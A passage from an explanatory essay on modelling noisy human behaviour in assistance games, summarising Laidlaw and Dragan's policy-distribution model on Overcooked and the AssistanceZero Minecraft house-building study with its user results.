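Each action the observer sees then makes some policies more likely and others less likely. The formula also needs starting weights, which set how consistent people are assumed to be before reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan chose weights that favour policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

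A two-route version that counts only one day's reward shows the size of the effect. Suppose β times the advantage of route B is 2. The maximum causal entropy model gives route A a probability of 12 percent every day. With Laidlaw and Dragan's starting weights, the distribution over policies gives route A a probability of 20 percent at first, 71 percent after she has taken it once, and 93 percent after she has taken it four times.

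Real tasks have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list stands for one policy, and the training favoured policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict each next action from the game so far. None of this required data from people, because the researchers already knew the reward.

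One test compared models' predictions with recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The recordings were about three minutes long and came from three kitchen layouts. In all three, neither the maximum causal entropy model nor a model of perfect play predicted the players' actions better than chance. The distribution over policies did nearly as well as imitation learning, which had trained on many other recordings from the same kitchens.

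The comparison with chance makes the maximum causal entropy model look worse than it should. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the maximum causal entropy model predicted better but was still behind the other two. Leaving them out also showed that the reward matters, because a distribution over random policies, which ignored the reward, had seemed to predict well but now did badly.

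Laidlaw and Dragan also did not fit β to the players. They used β = 10 for both models, because with any more noise the simulated cooks earned almost nothing. The underlying problem may be that making soup takes a long series of correct steps, so frequent independent errors ruin it. A real player can be inefficient in the same way every time and still deliver the soup.

The tests of collaboration used a simulated partner trained to imitate separate recordings of real players. Micah Carroll and colleagues had earlier found that scores with this kind of partner correlate well with scores with real people. Assistants trained alongside the maximum causal entropy model tended to do poorly. Those trained with the distribution over policies did consistently better and came close to assistants trained with an imitation of real players.

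Assistants with a memory of the partner's earlier actions did about as well as those without one, so the improvement does not seem to come from learning the partner's habits during a game. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train. Training with many different partners may have been what helped the assistants without memory.

Laidlaw and Dragan also argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot be used to infer the correct reward from behaviour. This is too strong as a general rule, since Skalse and Abate proved that even a wrong model can identify the best policies for people who take the best actions most often. But the concern is fair for people with bad habits, such as the walker on route A, who never takes the best action. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test whether their model infers rewards better, and left that to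 future work.

Forgetting also causes errors that are not independent. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant helps a user find a goal. The assistant knows where the goal is but not how quickly the user forgets what she has seen, so it must infer this from her behaviour. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone and to adjust the kind and timing of its help for others. All the users were simulated, and they forgot in the way the assistant's model assumed.

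### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with three for the robot arm. A person and an assistant build a house together in a world based on the video game Minecraft. The person sees the planned house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Each action earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes it further away.

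There are too many possible houses for the assistant to keep a probability for each one, so a neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position. It also predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, but it learned to do almost nothing because most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were mistakes. With a simulated partner, the best version of that method built 7 percent of the house. The search-based method, AssistanceZero, built 27 percent and cut the number of blocks the partner had to place or break from 200 to 158.

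To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of the person. They compared eight. Two simply pursued the reward, and one of these had an entropy bonus, which makes it an approximation to the maximum causal entropy model. Three imitated real players, using up to 18 recorded games by five people. The last three combined imitation with planning. These are the results for both reward-based models and for the versions of the others that used all 18 games:

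| Model of the person | Prediction error, people building alone | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with entropy bonus | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward with AlphaZero planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The prediction error is the average logarithmic penalty per action. If the logarithms are natural, as usual, guessing uniformly among the game's 20,000 or more actions would score about 10. The model with the entropy bonus did worse than that. It also built much faster than real people, completing 96 percent of the house after five minutes, compared with 42 percent for people. The researchers used only one setting for the entropy bonus, so a noisier version might have come closer to human behaviour.

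The imitation model predicted single actions best, but it built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. The combined model starts from the imitation model and searches for moves that earn more reward, with a penalty for departing from what the imitation model would do. This resembles Ortega and Braun's theory, with the default behaviour learned from watching people. The model that the researchers chose therefore still treats people as pursuing reward noisily, but it starts from their habits instead of uniform randomness.

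They chose it partly by training an assistant with each of the eight models and pairing every assistant with every model. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best. All the partners in this comparison were simulated. Real people worked only with the assistant trained with the chosen model, so the evidence that a reward-based model produces a worse assistant for real people is indirect.

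In the study with real users, 16 people each built one house five times. The first round was practice. In the other four, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which assistant they had. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, on a scale starting at 1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove the rest.

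The two AI assistants differed in their training method as well as in their use of a model of human behaviour, so the ratings do not isolate the model's contribution. But they show that an assistance game can produce useful help for real people when there are far too many possible goals to list.

Because the researchers assigned each house, they could compare what the assistant built with what the person was trying to build. Some of the help, such as digging out a foundation after the person had marked its outline, needed little knowledge of the goal, but removing the right blocks after a correction required the assistant to infer something specific about the plan. The assistant already knew that the person wanted to complete a fixed plan and that every block counted equally. The study did not test whether it could learn the goals of someone designing her own house, who might change her mind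 halfway through or care more about the windows than the back wall.
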